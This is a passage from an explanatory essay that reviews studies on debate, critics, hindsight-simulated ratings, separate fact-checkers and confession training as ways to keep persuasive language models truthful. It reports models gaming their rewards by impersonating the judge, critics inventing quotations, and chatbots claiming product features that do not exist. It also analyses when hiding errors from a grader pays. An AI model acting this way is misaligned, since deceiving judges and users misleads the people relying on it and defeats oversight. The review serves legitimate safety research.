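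*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who could read the story argued before a judge who could not, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. A program marked the quotations that matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those. For comparison, a single model, called a consultant, argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

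| Judge | No help | Lone consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, mainly by generating up to 32 drafts of each argument and having another model pick the most persuasive. The language model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Selection helped debaters most when they defended the right answer, but it helped consultants most when they defended the wrong one. Accuracy fell when the British researchers used the same kind of selection to filter Llama's drafts, but the debate results show that optimizing for persuasion does not always reduce accuracy.

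However, the judge's verdict improved, while the accuracy of the debaters' claims did not. The researchers had assigned half of the debaters a wrong answer to defend.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win such debates, rather than only selecting among drafts. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When they trained a consultant, the judge sided with it 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant tended to quote less and repeat itself.

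They also tested how much of the benefit came from rebuttal. Judges were right 68% of the time with a lone consultant and 77% of the time in debates. When judges read two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without seeing the other's case, they were right 75% of the time. Most of the advantage came from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. A voter who talked to only one campaign's chatbot would be in the position of the judge with a lone consultant, but might get much of the benefit of a debate by also talking to a rival campaign's chatbot.

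### An opponent during training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of the trained model's own answers. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version, and also saw a short criticism in the other. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

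Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near that peak. Training directly on the right answers produced a peak of 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

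The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training. But accuracy may have lasted partly because the solver moved more slowly toward answers that fooled the judge. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training with two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. By the end of training, it rarely conceded, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution it was criticizing. Letting the solver reply to the criticism made that judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells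 and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

### What the opponent and the judge must be able to do

A simple calculation shows when an opponent makes the truth pay. As in the earlier example of raters who notice some errors, suppose a false claim gains g points if it survives and loses k points if the judge accepts a criticism of it. A true claim scores zero if it survives and also loses k points if the judge accepts a criticism. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a criticism of a false claim, and u the chance that it accepts one of a true claim. True claims score higher on average if

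v > (g + u·k) / (g + k)

With g = 0.5 and k = 2, v must exceed 20% if the judge never accepts unfair criticisms, and 44% if the judge accepts 30% of them. An opponent that makes the judge doubt true and false claims equally doesn't help unless the judge ends up rejecting everything, in which case both kinds of claim earn the same. The opponent has to find real errors, and the judge has to tell fair criticisms from unfair ones.

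*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found support for both conditions. The judges saw a complete programming problem or logic puzzle and decided whether a stronger model's answer was correct. The researchers scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale in three of five model pairings and had no significant effect in the other two.

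In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Because no pairing met only one of these conditions, the experiment doesn't show whether either would be enough by itself. Most of the benefit in the successful pairings came from rejecting wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference.

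The judge also needs a way to check the debaters' claims. When Khan and colleagues removed the system of marked quotations, accuracy fell because debaters defending wrong answers could lie more easily, for example by inventing a version of the story in which their answer was right. An argument about net zero would raise the same problem. If one model cites an invented study of heating bills and the other objects that no such study exists, a voter who can't look it up has only the models' own claims to go on.

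Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates on little-known scientific and technological topics, with no hidden text for the debaters to quote. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When they heard from a single consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports debate, but people who judged debates were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The percentages suggest groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. Results varied more when language models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite statistically significant.

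People can also be swayed by rhetoric unrelated to the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), 369 people judged debates about detective mysteries, and devices such as jargon and logical fallacies moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The researchers had kept only debates in which the devices swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. If both sides can use these devices equally well, the devices weaken the reward for truth but don't reverse it.

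AI debaters may also be more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect on subjective questions. On factual questions, this effect would favour the truth only where the models' beliefs were correct, and two copies of one model would share the same mistaken beliefs.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

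Later events expose some false claims even without an opponent to challenge them. The chatbot that falsely reported a successful flight booking would have lost reward if users had rated it after reaching the airport.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and the model can raise those expectations by lying. In hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to the model and makes a decision. A second model then simulates the result, and the user rates the advice only after learning the result.

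The simulator predicts the result of the decision without using what the adviser told the user. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can therefore help even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the adviser can't improve the simulated result by describing the choice inaccurately.

Researchers tested the method with shopping, restaurant and course advice. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had access to the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A Llama model trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. During training, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their choices fell.

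The researchers then had 200 people use one of two Llama models, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings after a simulated outcome. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. The last column shows how often buyers chose to return the product.

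| Training | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the model trained on immediate ratings and the one trained with hindsight almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so an immediate rating would have done little to show which model was honest. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a test of factual question answering, the model trained with hindsight scored 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the original model and 0.38 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

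The method depends on a result that someone can observe or simulate well, and that reflects whether the advice was true. A product list shows whether a television has 8K resolution, but there is no comparable list for what net zero will cost by 2050, and a model asked to simulate that cost might make the same errors as the persuader. A voter who believes an invented study may never experience a consequence that reveals it was made up. Even in the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have discovered that the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good product.

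### An adviser's track record

Users can also penalize inaccuracy by trusting an adviser less after it has been wrong. Accuracy would then help a persuader influence the same people again. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people do lose trust in this way.

In the first of their four experiments, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Depending on the student's group, it defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer.

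On the fifth question, which students were unsure about, a model that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so four errors in a row had weakened the model's influence but not removed it.

Later experiments showed that this depended on feedback. In the paper's summary figures, people who received feedback followed a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that without feedback a good record gave the model no advantage. People apparently did not detect the errors from the conversations alone, even over several questions.

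Being right also did little to help the model persuade people. In the last conversation of the first experiment, it succeeded 76% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 82% of the time when arguing for a false one, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. This fits the results with lone consultants, whose persuasiveness also did little to lead judges to the truth.

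Even with feedback, a model's track record affects its training only if the reward includes later conversations. If the reward is total success over a series of conversations with the same person, the summary figures imply that a record of constant error would lower the model's success rate by up to 46 percentage points in each later conversation. All the experiments on training for persuasion described so far instead gave the reward at the end of a single conversation, so any later loss of success would not have reduced it.

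### Giving persuasion and checking to different agents

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest protecting a hard-to-measure task by giving it to someone else. They consider an employer who can divide many small tasks between two workers. Under extra assumptions that make the problem solvable, they find that only one worker should be responsible for each task, and that the tasks that are easiest to measure should all go to the same worker, who should get stronger rewards and work harder. This holds even if the two workers are identical, because dividing the tasks this way stops a reward for one kind of work from drawing effort away from the other.

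In the earlier example with γ = 0.5 and m = 1, a single agent with a reward of 2 for persuasion put 2 units of effort into persuasion and none into accuracy. Suppose one agent now only persuades, while a second only checks facts for a fixed wage. The persuader still puts in 2 units. The checker puts in 1, because it cares somewhat about accuracy and has no persuasion work that would make checking harder.

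The joint surplus is then 4.5. With a single agent, it was 2.67 when the principal could not measure accuracy and 4.67 when it could. Dividing the tasks therefore achieves almost as much as measuring accuracy, though some of the gain comes from having a second worker whose first units of effort are easy. The arrangement also depends on the checker's own motive, because a checker with m = 0 and a fixed wage would do nothing.

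For language models, a separate model could check the persuader's drafts and delete false claims. Training the persuader would not change the checker's accuracy. In the 500 British conversations with the highest predicted persuasion, the models made about 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were false. A checker that removed 80% of the false claims and wrongly removed 5% of the true ones would leave about 16 claims per conversation, of which 8% were false.

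The developer must still decide whether to base the persuasion reward on the checked version or the original draft. If the reward is based on the checked version, false claims that the checker catches earn nothing, but those it misses are still rewarded, so the persuader can learn to produce the kind it misses. If the reward is based on the original draft, the persuader isn't rewarded for evading the checker, but it is still rewarded for inventing evidence, which leaves the checker more to remove. Either way, the checker should get no share of the persuasion reward, because that would reward it for letting persuasive falsehoods through.

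### Confessions from the same model

OpenAI has tried a similar division within one model. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an experimental way of training models to admit when they have disobeyed instructions or cut corners. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5 Thinking, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*.

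After its ordinary answer, the model produces a second output, the confession, whose reward depends only on its honesty. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself. Unlike a real informant, the model is rewarded for the report and also keeps whatever it gained from the misconduct. The researchers hypothesize that this will teach models to confess as honestly as possible.

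Suppose an honest confession earns 1 point. A false denial earns nothing if the grader detects it, which happens with probability v, and 1 point otherwise. Confessing then scores v points higher on average. If confessing also reduced the model's original reward by p points, the advantage would be v − p. With v = 0.3 and p = 0.5, denial would score higher on average. With p = 0, confessing scores higher on average as long as the grader detects some false denials. The grader must also be able to reject confessions to faults the model did not commit, or it would reward confessing to everything.

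Confessions do not remove the incentive to make false claims, because the original reward stays the same. A sales model trained this way could still invent a feature and then admit it in a confession that the customer never sees. The developer could withhold the pitch or warn the customer. But if the developer began using confessions to penalize pitches during training, p would rise above zero, and the model would again have an incentive to hide its errors.

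The comparison with job design fails because one network produces both the answer and the confession. Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers have separate skills, so rewarding one does not change what another can do. But training the network on its answers changes many of the parameters that also produce its confessions. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors became worse at detecting fabrications the longer they trained for persuasion. Even an honest confession can reveal only the false claims that the model can detect, so training for persuasion could make confessions less complete.

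Shared parameters could also help, if training the model to confess honestly made its answers more honest too. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could train a model on persuasion and confessions together. They could then compare its confessions with reports on the same answers from a copy not trained on persuasion, and count the false claims in its answers with and without confession training.
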